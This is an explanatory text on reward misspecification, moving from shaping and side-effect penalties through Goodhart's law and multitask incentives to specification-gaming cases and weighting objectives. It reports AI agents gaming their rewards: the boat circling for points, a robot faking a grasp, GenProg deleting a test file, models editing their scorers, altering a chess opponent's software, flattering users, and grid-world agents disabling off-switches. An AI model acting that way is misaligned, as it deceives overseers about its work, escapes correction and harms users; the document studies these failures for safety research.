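*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that a bad estimate can slow training, and proposes using the agent's own current estimate of V* as the potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these hints makes the same updates as one without hints that starts with Φ added to its value estimates. Experience can therefore correct a bad potential, just as it can correct a bad initial estimate.

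### When a means earns its own reward

Without this protection, even a small hint can do a lot of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an agent that moves between three states.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε |
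| Intermediate goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the final goal |
| Final goal | M, a large number | Return to the common state |

People want the highest average reward per step. The best policy always tries to move on and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy stays at the intermediate goal forever and averages −1.

In the next case, the proxy is correct except at the intermediate goal, where it gives M/20 instead of −1. The averages below are for M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

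| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always try to move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the intermediate goal | −1 | 5 |

The proxy reward for the final goal is still 20 times the reward for the intermediate one. But an agent that collects the 100 then has to spend about 100 steps in the common state before it can move on again, while an agent that stays at the intermediate goal collects 5 at every step. According to the formulas, the agent gets stuck at the intermediate goal whenever ε is below 1/19, however large M is. At ε = 0.01, any proxy reward above 0.99 at the intermediate goal is enough to keep it there.

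The theorem covers proxies that mix up reward with value. In this setting, a state's value V* is the reward the best policy would go on to collect from that state, measured relative to the long-run average. The intermediate goal has a poor reward but a very high value, because the final goal is one step away. A proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, after rescaling or adding a constant, it equals

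(1 − β) × r + β × V*,

where r is the true reward and β is above 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy for the proxy earns a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For β = 0.1, an ε below 0.033 and an M above 900 are therefore sufficient.

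V* is ideal as a potential because the agent gains once from entering the intermediate goal and gets nothing for staying there. If the agent instead collects V* as a reward at every step, the result is the worst possible policy.

In the shop, the final goal might be a large catering contract. If the agent earns points for every day of talks with a buyer, and new buyers rarely appear, it scores highest by keeping the talks going and never signing.

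### Whether real reward functions make this mistake

Marklund and colleagues argue that real reward functions are prone to treating means as ends. Designers often add points for intermediate steps when they write rewards by hand. Rewards learned from people's choices have a subtler problem, because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen later. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes enjoyment will cook more vegetables, when the person would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

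A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and assume that they prefer the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state in which each clip ends. They prove that if each pair shows two single steps from the same state, and the pairs link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward is V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this conflation leads to the worst policy for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can have the same effect.

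This proof assumes that people judge future value correctly and that the data never run out. The evidence from trained agents is more limited. Marklund and colleagues cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It stopped at the top rung and stayed there because it received learned reward for being in a promising position. In *Private Eye*, the agent should have jumped up to catch a suspect hiding in a window. Instead, it kept moving left and right below the window, which earned learned reward but no points in the game.

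Marklund and colleagues also describe hypothetical cases, including an AI therapist that gets a reward whenever a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. They concede that their theorem applies only to the three-state example and that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. They expect similar failures where high-reward states are hard to revisit and some low-reward state on the way to them is easy to stay in. Many business tasks seem to fit that description, including any sale that ends a negotiation.

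A learned reward that reflects the future isn't always harmful. Knox et al. (2024) consider an agent whose reward for each action is its optimal advantage, meaning how far the action falls short of the best one available. This reward preserves the best policies and, on average, equals the one given by potential-based shaping with Φ = V*. But agents trained on approximations of the optimal advantage did poorly in a set of tasks with definite endings, so the guarantee may not hold given the errors in real data.

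### Penalising side effects

Hints tell the agent how to reach a goal that the designer has written down. Side-effect penalties are for the goals that the designer has left out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase on the shortest path. Nobody can list every vase in advance. A ban on irreversible actions would protect them all, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

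reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the agent has changed the world and β is the penalty's weight (unrelated to the β above). With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

The designer has to choose a baseline, and each obvious choice creates a bad incentive.

| Baseline | Bad incentive | Example |
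|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | To prevent changes that others cause | The agent takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | To undo its own good work | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then puts it back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | To cause harm that arrives later | The agent puts a vase on the belt, and it breaks a few steps afterwards |

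The designer can fix the last problem by simulating what would happen next from both states if the agent did nothing more, and comparing the results.

The designer must also choose the measure d carefully. A simple option is to measure how hard it is to return to the baseline, but any irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world, counts improvements as zero, and averages the results. Breaking a hundred vases then receives a larger penalty than breaking one because it puts many more states out of reach.

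Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure impact by what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could earn on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

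Suppose the shop's agent considers selling the refrigerator. If it does nothing, it could earn 10 from cold drinks, 8 from newspapers and 2 from furniture. After the sale, it could earn 5 from cold drinks, 8 from newspapers and 5 from furniture, since there is room for a sofa. The sizes of the changes add up to 5 + 0 + 3 = 8, and dividing by the original total of 20 gives 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the agent loses 0.2 from its reward for the sale.

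The formula penalises the gain in furniture as well as the loss in cold drinks. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch, because an agent that does so can achieve more on almost every goal than one that has been shut down.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world passed all five tests. An ordinary learner failed three because it pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. Relative reachability, in its original form, failed two because it disabled the off-switch and put a rescued vase back on the belt. In the crate test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, which suggests that an action that damages one goal often damages many others.

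These results reflect the choice of baseline and the counting of gains more than how the two methods measure impact. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used the same design choices. Krakovna and colleagues later combined it with the baseline that skips only the latest action, and found that the combination avoided interference, undoing and indifference to the size of the damage.

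### Setting the weight on side effects

When the penalty weight λ is too low, the penalty doesn't outweigh the gain from a shortcut, and in Turner and colleagues' crate test the side effects came back. When λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty fraction is then 1, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative. In the off-switch test, a simpler version that learned without a model of the world left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

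Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than starting low, since an agent that is too cautious only fails to do its job. But the designer can't tell from this procedure how much harm the final setting allows. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) still list the lack of a principled way to choose λ as a limitation of the method. Their own method adjusts the weight during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones.

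The method also treats inaction as harmless, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. That suits a robot in a room full of vases, but an agent in a shop can do harm by ignoring a customer's complaint or letting the fire insurance lapse. No value of λ would discourage either.

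## Proxy measures that came apart from their goals, 1975 to 2026

Long before anyone trained an AI agent on a reward, central banks, insurers and schools set targets that people could meet without serving the intended goal.

### Money targets and Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. They chose to target the amount of money in the economy, which they could influence and which moved with inflation. Economists count money in several ways. Narrow money, or M1, is mainly cash and the deposits people use for payments. Broad money, or M3, adds other bank deposits, including large ones that companies make to earn interest. Each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with national income had been most stable.

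By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He had noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets.

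The oil shock and a property crash could explain why relationships broke down in general, but not why the chosen measures did worst. One possible reason is that when a central bank picks the most stable-looking of several noisy relationships, that stability is probably partly luck, which is unlikely to continue. The other is that people changed their behaviour because of the target. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* cites Andersen (1985), who compared developed economies and found that the targeted measure in each country behaved differently from the others. That fits a change in behaviour, though the way central banks picked their targets could also explain some of the difference.

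Economists call the second explanation the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A new policy gives people a reason to behave differently, so relationships from before the policy may no longer hold. Goodhart considers his own law a little broader because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, and may overlook manipulation that helps them claim success.

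From 1973 the Bank of England had a tool for restraining broad money, nicknamed the corset, which penalised any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate. Such a bank had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest, starting at 5% of a small excess and rising to 50% of a large one. The Bank of England (1982), in *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, found that the corset largely contained the growth of large deposits. But it also encouraged banks and their customers to do the same business in forms the measure did not count.

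For example, a company that wanted a loan could write a bill promising to pay in three months. A bank guaranteed the bill for a fee, and an investor bought it. The company had its money and the investor had a safe asset, much as if the investor had made a deposit and the bank had lent it to the company. But no deposit appeared on the bank's balance sheet, so measured money did not rise. After Britain abolished exchange controls in 1979, customers could also move deposits and loans to banks abroad. The government ended the corset in June 1980.

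The measure could also rise when spending had not. Banks were slow to change the interest they charged on overdrafts, while the rate on large deposits moved daily. A company that borrowed £1 million at 12% and deposited it at 13% would make £10,000 a year and add £1 million to broad money. This "round tripping" became profitable when short-term interest rates rose quickly, so a rise in rates, which was supposed to slow the growth of money, could speed it up. In 1973, when bank rates rose sharply, M3 grew by 28% and M1 by less than 6%.

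In Pan and colleagues' terms, the money target was an ontological error because it used deposit growth as a proxy for inflationary pressure. The corset added a scope error because it covered only the deposits on banks' own books. Neither error was misweighting, so changing the size of the penalty would not have corrected the measure.

The British case is a less clear example than its reputation suggests. The government published its first target in July 1976, a year after Goodhart's remark. Hotson (2010), who worked at the Bank of England for most of the period, recalls in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that officials never had a usable statistical model of broad money. A 1977 internal note reported that two of his colleagues had looked for a simple equation and failed to find one. The relationship for M1, which was not the target, held reasonably well in the 1970s. Officials controlled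 broad money through government borrowing, sales of government debt and bank lending. Hotson thinks the target's real purpose was to restrain public spending.

If so, the target may have partly served its purpose even when it was a poor guide to inflation. The government also did not always follow it. In 1980 it cut interest rates by one percentage point in July and by two more in November, although money was still growing faster than the target allowed. It stopped publishing monetary targets in 1987.

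### From a regularity to any measure

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities. She drew on an earlier version by Keith Hoskin. One of her examples is the upper second-class degree. As more students are expected to get one, employers learn less from the grade about any particular student.

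Strathern's version is easier to remember, but it states a rule about every measure, whereas Goodhart described a statistical relationship that tends to collapse. Both leave open whether anything besides the measure gets worse. For example, a degree can become uninformative while students learn as much as before. Reward hacking also requires that pursuing the measure lowers the true objective.

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His example was the achievement test, which can be a good sign of what pupils know if teachers are aiming at general competence. When teachers aim at the scores instead, the scores lose that value and the teaching gets worse.

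### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Management scholar Steven Kerr collected such cases in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay health claims accurately, and it tracked returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when they are paid too little but rarely when they are paid too much. Staff therefore learned to pay whenever they were in doubt, which kept recorded complaints low but led the company to overpay.

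The missing term here is overpayment. Giving complaints more weight would not have corrected the error, since it would only have made staff more generous. Kerr's example of universities is closer to misweighting. Universities hope for good teaching and good research, and usually consider both, but give research much more weight in promotions. A professor who responds to those weights will neglect students.

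Boettger and Greer (1994) defend such rewards in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations, including some that Kerr criticises, often need to serve two contradictory goals at once. A university might reward research because teaching already has other support, such as professional pride or students' complaints. An outsider who sees only the reward can't tell whether the unrewarded goal is being neglected. The argument depends on that other support existing, and an agent trained from scratch on a reward has nothing like professional pride to make it pursue the unrewarded goal.

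### Why strong pay for one task can ruin another

Kerr described the problem with examples. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained it with a model of an employer and a worker who has more than one task. They wanted to explain why many workers get a fixed wage, when standard economic theory predicted that employers would tie pay closely to any results they could measure.

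Take their example of a teacher whose school considers paying for test scores. The teacher spends t₁ hours on the basic skills in the test and t₂ hours on things the school can't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The test score x equals t₁ plus random noise with variance σ², and pay is

s + bx,

where s is a fixed wage and b is the bonus rate. The teacher has exponential utility with a degree of caution r, so the value of the job to the teacher is

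s + bt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rb²σ²,

where C is the personal cost of the effort. The last term is the variance penalty from the theory of risk, with λ = r/2. If V(t₁, t₂) is the value of the teaching to the school, the combined gain to school and teacher is

V(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rb²σ².

The wage s drops out because it only moves money between the school and the teacher. The school must choose the b that maximizes this gain, knowing that the teacher will respond to b.

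Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result requires two further assumptions. First, the teacher doesn't care how the working day is divided between the two tasks, so the cost depends only on the total t₁ + t₂. The teacher also enjoys work up to a point and will do that much without a bonus. Second, the unmeasured task is essential, so V is zero if t₂ is zero.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, let V = 10√(t₁t₂) and let the cost be ½(t₁ + t₂ − 8)², so the teacher is happiest working 8 hours.

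| Bonus per point | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without a bonus, the teacher works 8 hours and is willing to divide them as the school asks. With a bonus of 2, the teacher works 10 hours, stopping when the bonus no longer outweighs the effort of another hour. But moving an hour from untested to tested skills raises pay without adding work, so the teacher spends all 10 hours on tested skills, and the best bonus is therefore zero.

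This holds even if the teacher is indifferent to risk (r = 0) and the test is perfectly accurate (σ² = 0), so it does not depend on protecting the teacher from risk. A better test of basic skills would not help, because the rest of what the teacher teaches would still be untested.

A bonus of one cent would have the same effect on t₂ in this example, which is hardly realistic. If teachers prefer some variety in their work, the effect is more gradual. Suppose each extra hour on tested skills takes d hours away from untested ones. Ignoring risk, and as long as the teacher does some of both, the best bonus is

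b = V₁ − dV₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the values to the school of a little more work on tested and untested skills. If V₁ is 10, V₂ is 16 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 2. If V₂ is 24, it is −2, so the school would do better to penalise high test scores. If d is negative, meaning that work on one skill makes the other easier to teach, the best bonus is more than 10. Risk and a noisy test bring the bonus closer to zero.

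Besides weakening the bonus, the employer can forbid activities that compete for the worker's time, or divide the work into separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, under their assumptions, one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another should get the rest. In a school, one teacher would teach basic skills and another would teach higher-level thinking.

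The evidence comes from patterns in business, not experiments. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's own about 30% of their restaurants and franchise the others. A franchise owner pays at most 10% of sales to the company and keeps the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus. In the model, this is because the value of the restaurant itself is hard to measure, and a manager on commission could neglect it without losing money later, as an owner would. Other theories could explain the same pattern, including differences in who chooses to buy a franchise.

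The bonus rate b corresponds to the weight on a term in an AI agent's reward, and the untested skills correspond to a missing term. But the fixed wage works only because the teacher will do some useful work without a bonus and is willing to follow instructions, while an untrained agent that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing. The closest equivalent to the teacher on a fixed wage would be a language model that already behaves tolerably well, which a developer can leave alone or train only lightly on whatever is easy to score.

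### Machines that found the gap

The same problem occurred in early learning programs, even though no one was cheating. Designers specified a score, and the program's search raised it in a way they had not considered.

| System | Goal | Proxy | What raised the proxy | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb (about 1983) | Find rules that help solve problems | Credit for contributing to a success | A rule took credit for what other rules had done | Programmers moved part of the code to where the rules could not change it |
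| Karl Sims's simulated creatures (1994) | Walk or crawl to a target | Reaching the target | Creatures grew tall and rigid, then fell over onto it | Taller creatures started farther away |
| A Lego Mindstorms robot (2004) | Follow a marked path | Staying on the path | The robot zigzagged backwards and repeated the first straight stretch | Researchers added a reward for moving forward |

In each case the odd behaviour was easy to see, and the designers could then correct it. Neither the robot's reward nor the reward for the bicycle that rode in circles had a term for progress, though the bicycle was rewarded for moving in the right direction.

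The most famous example comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI used in 2016 in an internal test of how well agents learn racing games. Players normally try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. It gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect how well an agent raced.

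OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was still about 20% higher than human players averaged, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

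Someone who read only the scores would have concluded that the agent was better than people at the game. The researchers found the problem because they could watch the boat. The score lacked a term for finishing, and changing the number of points per target would not have made the agent race. A bonus for finishing might have, but only if it was worth more points than the laps the agent could do in the remaining time.

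OpenAI suggested several alternatives to a hand-written score, including human demonstrations and human feedback. It also warned about an agent that learns what generally matters from many similar games. If the penalty for leaving the road is small in all of them, the agent may apply the same small penalty even where leaving the road is dangerous. Its objective would then include the right penalty but give it a weight suited to a different situation.

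Human feedback can also diverge from the designers' goal. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts from video. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This was an ontological error, because the training signal measured whether the grasp looked successful rather than whether it was. Giving the judges' approval more weight would have made the error worse.

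### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies apply the same kind of score to billions of posts, using weights that their designers choose by hand. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Facebook couldn't directly measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so it counted reactions, comments and reshares.

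In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published the main weights from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, three imaginary posts would score as follows.

| Post | Response | Points |
|---|---|---|
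| A photograph of a new baby | 100 likes | 100 |
| A misleading news story | 25 angry emojis | 125 |
| An insult to a political party | 5 long comments from people arguing | 150 |

Publishers and political parties could raise their scores by provoking people, and some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted towards more negative posts as a result. In October 2021, the *Washington Post* reported from internal documents that Facebook's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news.

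Facebook reduced the weight on the angry reaction from 5 to 4, then to 1.5, and in September 2020 to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. The weight of 5 was a clear case of misweighting, since it made the feed worse and, as far as this test could show, did not benefit the company.

Changing the weight on long comments wouldn't fix the comment term, because a count of them can't distinguish a family conversation from a quarrel between strangers. Facebook would need another measure, such as asking people whether an exchange was worth their time. The company's true objective is also open to dispute. Comments and reshares had been declining before the change, so executives may have wanted more activity as well as better conversations. To the extent that they wanted more activity, the feed was meeting their objective.

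"Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media" (Milli et al., 2025) reports an experiment on Twitter, now X, that compared what people respond to with what they say they want. Users gave their opinions of posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and of the latest posts from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose.

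The engagement score does not include what users say they want. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry and hostile posts, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, since people could prefer posts from their own side. Someone who thinks citizens should encounter opposing views would call that a misspecification too, so adding stated preferences to the score does not settle whether they are the true objective.

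Language models can reproduce the problem without further training. In 2024, Pan and different co-authors described models that use the results of their earlier actions to pursue a goal. A model asked to increase engagement can check which of its posts did best and write more like them. Its posts become more controversial and attract more responses, but they also become more toxic.

### An update that flattered its users

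On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted a more helpful assistant, but the new version noticeably flattered users, agreed with doubtful ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy", published that May. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

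This can happen even when the main signal stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If approval has weight w, the totals are 8 + 4w and 5 + 8w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w is above 0.75. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

This is misweighting, because the restraint on flattery was still part of the reward but had become too weak relative to the rest. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update included several other changes, such as one to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Without a test that removed them one at a time, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

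OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Detecting a flaw in a proxy requires evidence that does not come from the proxy, and the trial could not easily provide it because its users were giving the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

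Flattery was a known risk, since Wen and colleagues had found in 2024 that training on human feedback can make a model's answers more persuasive even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens so readily because people's many reasons for liking an answer are reduced to a single number. Surface features that often accompany good answers, such as length, politeness and agreement, still raise that number, and a model can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

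### Agents that go after the scorer

Flattery doesn't affect an automatic checker's score, but the checker may test only the final result. In mathematics, for example, a model that guesses an answer and invents the working gets the same reward as one that works the answer out. Wang and colleagues class this as exploiting what the score leaves out. Here the score omits the quality of the reasoning, and changing the weight on correct answers won't add it.

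An agent that can use a computer may also be able to interfere with the test that scores it. GenProg, a program that evolved repairs for faulty software, was once scored by a test that compared its output with the correct output in a file. GenProg deleted the file, and the test then recorded a success. It tried changes more or less at random and kept those that scored well, without any representation of what the file was for.

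Reasoning models can work out what the files in a task environment are for. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that recent models had changed the code that scored them and copied reference answers from the task files. When Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked models to win at chess against a much stronger program, some tried to delete or alter the opponent's software.

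The instruction "Win the game" omits the requirement to leave the opponent's software alone. A person would normally take that requirement for granted, so the chess result could reflect a poor reading of the instruction, a habit from training on tasks where such tricks were rewarded, or both. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The business agents of 2026 that lied to suppliers and withheld refunds did not tamper with their scorer. Their bank balances were accurate, but their objective had no term for honest dealing. If an agent changes the scorer, the score no longer measures what the agent has done, even if every term and weight in the formula is correct.

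## Weights as exchange rates: units, gaps and sudden switches

A score can measure every term accurately and still lead an agent to the wrong policy, because the weights set the exchange rates between terms. In the shop, where profit is measured in thousands of dollars, an agent with a service weight of w = 0.5 will give up as much as $500 of mean weekly profit for one more point of service. With a risk weight of λ = 0.3, it will give up as much as $300 to remove one unit of variance.

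### A policy that no service weight selects

Suppose the designer ignores risk (λ = 0) and scores each policy by profit plus w times service.

| w | Careful: 4 + 9w | Middle: 6 + 5w | Aggressive: 10 + 3w | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Aggressive |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | Aggressive |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 12.7 | Aggressive |
| 1.1 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 13.3 | Careful |
| 3 | 31 | 21 | 19 | Careful |

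A designer who slowly raises w from zero sees no change until w reaches 1. The agent then switches from the aggressive policy to the careful one, so service jumps from 3 to 9 and profit falls from $10,000 to $4,000. The middle policy, which the owner wants, does not score highest at any value of w.

Yet the middle policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The careful policy earns less, and the aggressive policy has worse service. Moving from the aggressive policy to the middle one costs $4,000 for 2 points of service, or $2,000 a point. Moving from the middle policy to the careful one costs another $2,000 for 4 points, or $500 a point. An agent willing to pay $2,000 a point for the first 2 points will also pay $500 a point for the next 4, so it never stops at the middle policy.

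A graph with service on the horizontal axis and profit, in thousands of dollars, on the vertical axis shows the same thing. All points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope −w, and the agent picks the policy on the highest such line. The aggressive policy is at (3, 10) and the careful policy at (9, 4). The line joining them passes through a profit of $8,000 at a service score of 5, but the middle policy earns only $6,000 there. Because the middle policy lies below this line, at least one of the other two beats it at every w. It would need a profit above $8,000 to win at some w.

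An agent that may choose between policies at random can reach points on the line itself. If it follows the aggressive policy with probability 2/3 each week and the careful policy with probability 1/3, its mean service is 5 and its mean profit is $8,000. On average this mix beats the middle policy, but the owner wants service of at least 5 every week, and service would be 3 in about two weeks out of three.

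*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines this gap and how evenly spaced weights can produce unevenly spaced results. Suppose a different shop can choose any service level s from 0 to 10, and its best possible profit is √(100 − s²). This curve has no gap, and every service level below 10 is best for some w. But weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to service levels of 0, 7.1, 8.9, 9.5 and 9.7. A designer who tried only these five weights would see nothing between 0 and 7.1 and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

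### Two weights that interact

A risk penalty alone selects the middle policy when λ is between 1/3 and 2/3, but only because higher variance happens to go with worse service in the shop. On a graph of profit against variance, the middle policy lies above the line joining the other two, so a risk weight can select it even though a service weight can't.

If the market becomes calmer and every variance halves, the middle policy wins only when λ is between 2/3 and 4/3. An agent whose designer had set λ at 0.5 then follows the aggressive policy, although no policy's profit or service has changed. If instead only the aggressive policy becomes steadier, with a variance of 4, it matches the middle policy on variance and earns $4,000 more, so the agent won't choose the middle policy at any λ.

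Testing the weights one at a time can also mislead.

| Weights | Careful | Middle | Aggressive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.3, w = 0 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | Aggressive |
| λ = 0, w = 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | Aggressive |
| λ = 0.3, w = 0.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 | Careful |

Together, the two weights move the agent's choice past the middle policy to the careful one. Neither weight changes the choice by itself, so a designer might think both were too weak to matter.

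The middle policy has a higher full score than the aggressive policy when 6λ + w > 2, and a higher one than the careful policy when 3λ + 4w < 2. It is selected only when both conditions hold. At λ = 0.3, that requires w between 0.2 and 0.275. When w is above 2/7 (about 0.29), no λ satisfies both. The owner cares a great deal about service, but a designer who therefore gave it a large weight would rule out the policy she wants.

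### Changing the units

Suppose a programmer restates profit in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands but leaves λ at 0.3 and w at 0. Every profit figure becomes 10 times as large, but every variance becomes 100 times as large because variance uses squared units.

| Policy | Score in thousands of dollars | Score in hundreds of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 − 0.3 = 3.7 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Middle | 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 | 60 − 120 = −60 |
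| Aggressive | 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 | 100 − 480 = −380 |

The choice flips from aggressive to careful, although nothing about the shop has changed. To keep the original behaviour, the programmer has to divide λ by 10 and multiply any service weight by 10. In single dollars, λ = 0.3 becomes 0.0003 and w = 0.5 becomes 500. A reader therefore cannot judge a weight's importance from its size without knowing the units. The same applies to Saidd's currency-trading reward, whose weights range from 0.01 to 2.00.

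Changing the scoring period from a week to a year has a different effect. If the 52 weeks are independent, the mean and variance of total profit are both 52 times as large, so λ can stay the same. But if the service score remains an average, w also has to be 52 times as large. Otherwise the agent will pay only $500 a year for a point of service, when the designer meant $500 a week.

### Combining goals without adding them

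Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards for different goals separate instead of adding them up at every step. In its single-policy form, which Skalse and Abate trace to Roijers and colleagues (2013), the designer states a rule for trading off the goals, and the agent learns one policy that does best by that rule. Skalse and Abate define several rules other than a weighted sum. Applied to profit and service in the shop, these rules give the following results.

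| Rule | How it ranks policies | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax, service first | By service, with profit used only to break ties | Careful |
| LexMax, profit first | By profit, with service used only to break ties | Aggressive |
| MaxMin | By the lower of the two numbers (4, 5 and 3) | Middle |
| MaxSat, with a target of 5 for each | By how many targets the policy meets (1, 2 and 1) | Middle |
| ConSat | By profit, among policies with service of at least 5 | Middle |

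These rules can select the middle policy, but their results also depend on the designer's choices. If profit is measured in hundreds of dollars, the lower numbers under MaxMin become 9, 5 and 3, and the careful policy wins. ConSat ranks the three policies as the owner does, but it applies to expected totals, so an agent that could choose at random would prefer the mixture of aggressive and careful weeks, which has a mean service of 5 and a mean profit of $8,000.

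Sharp rules are also awkward for learning algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. Skalse and Abate suggest that an algorithm could follow the slope of any smooth rule directly, and they mention a soft version of MaxMin, but they leave the development of such methods to future work. One smooth substitute for the lower of two numbers is

−ln(e^(−profit) + e^(−service)),

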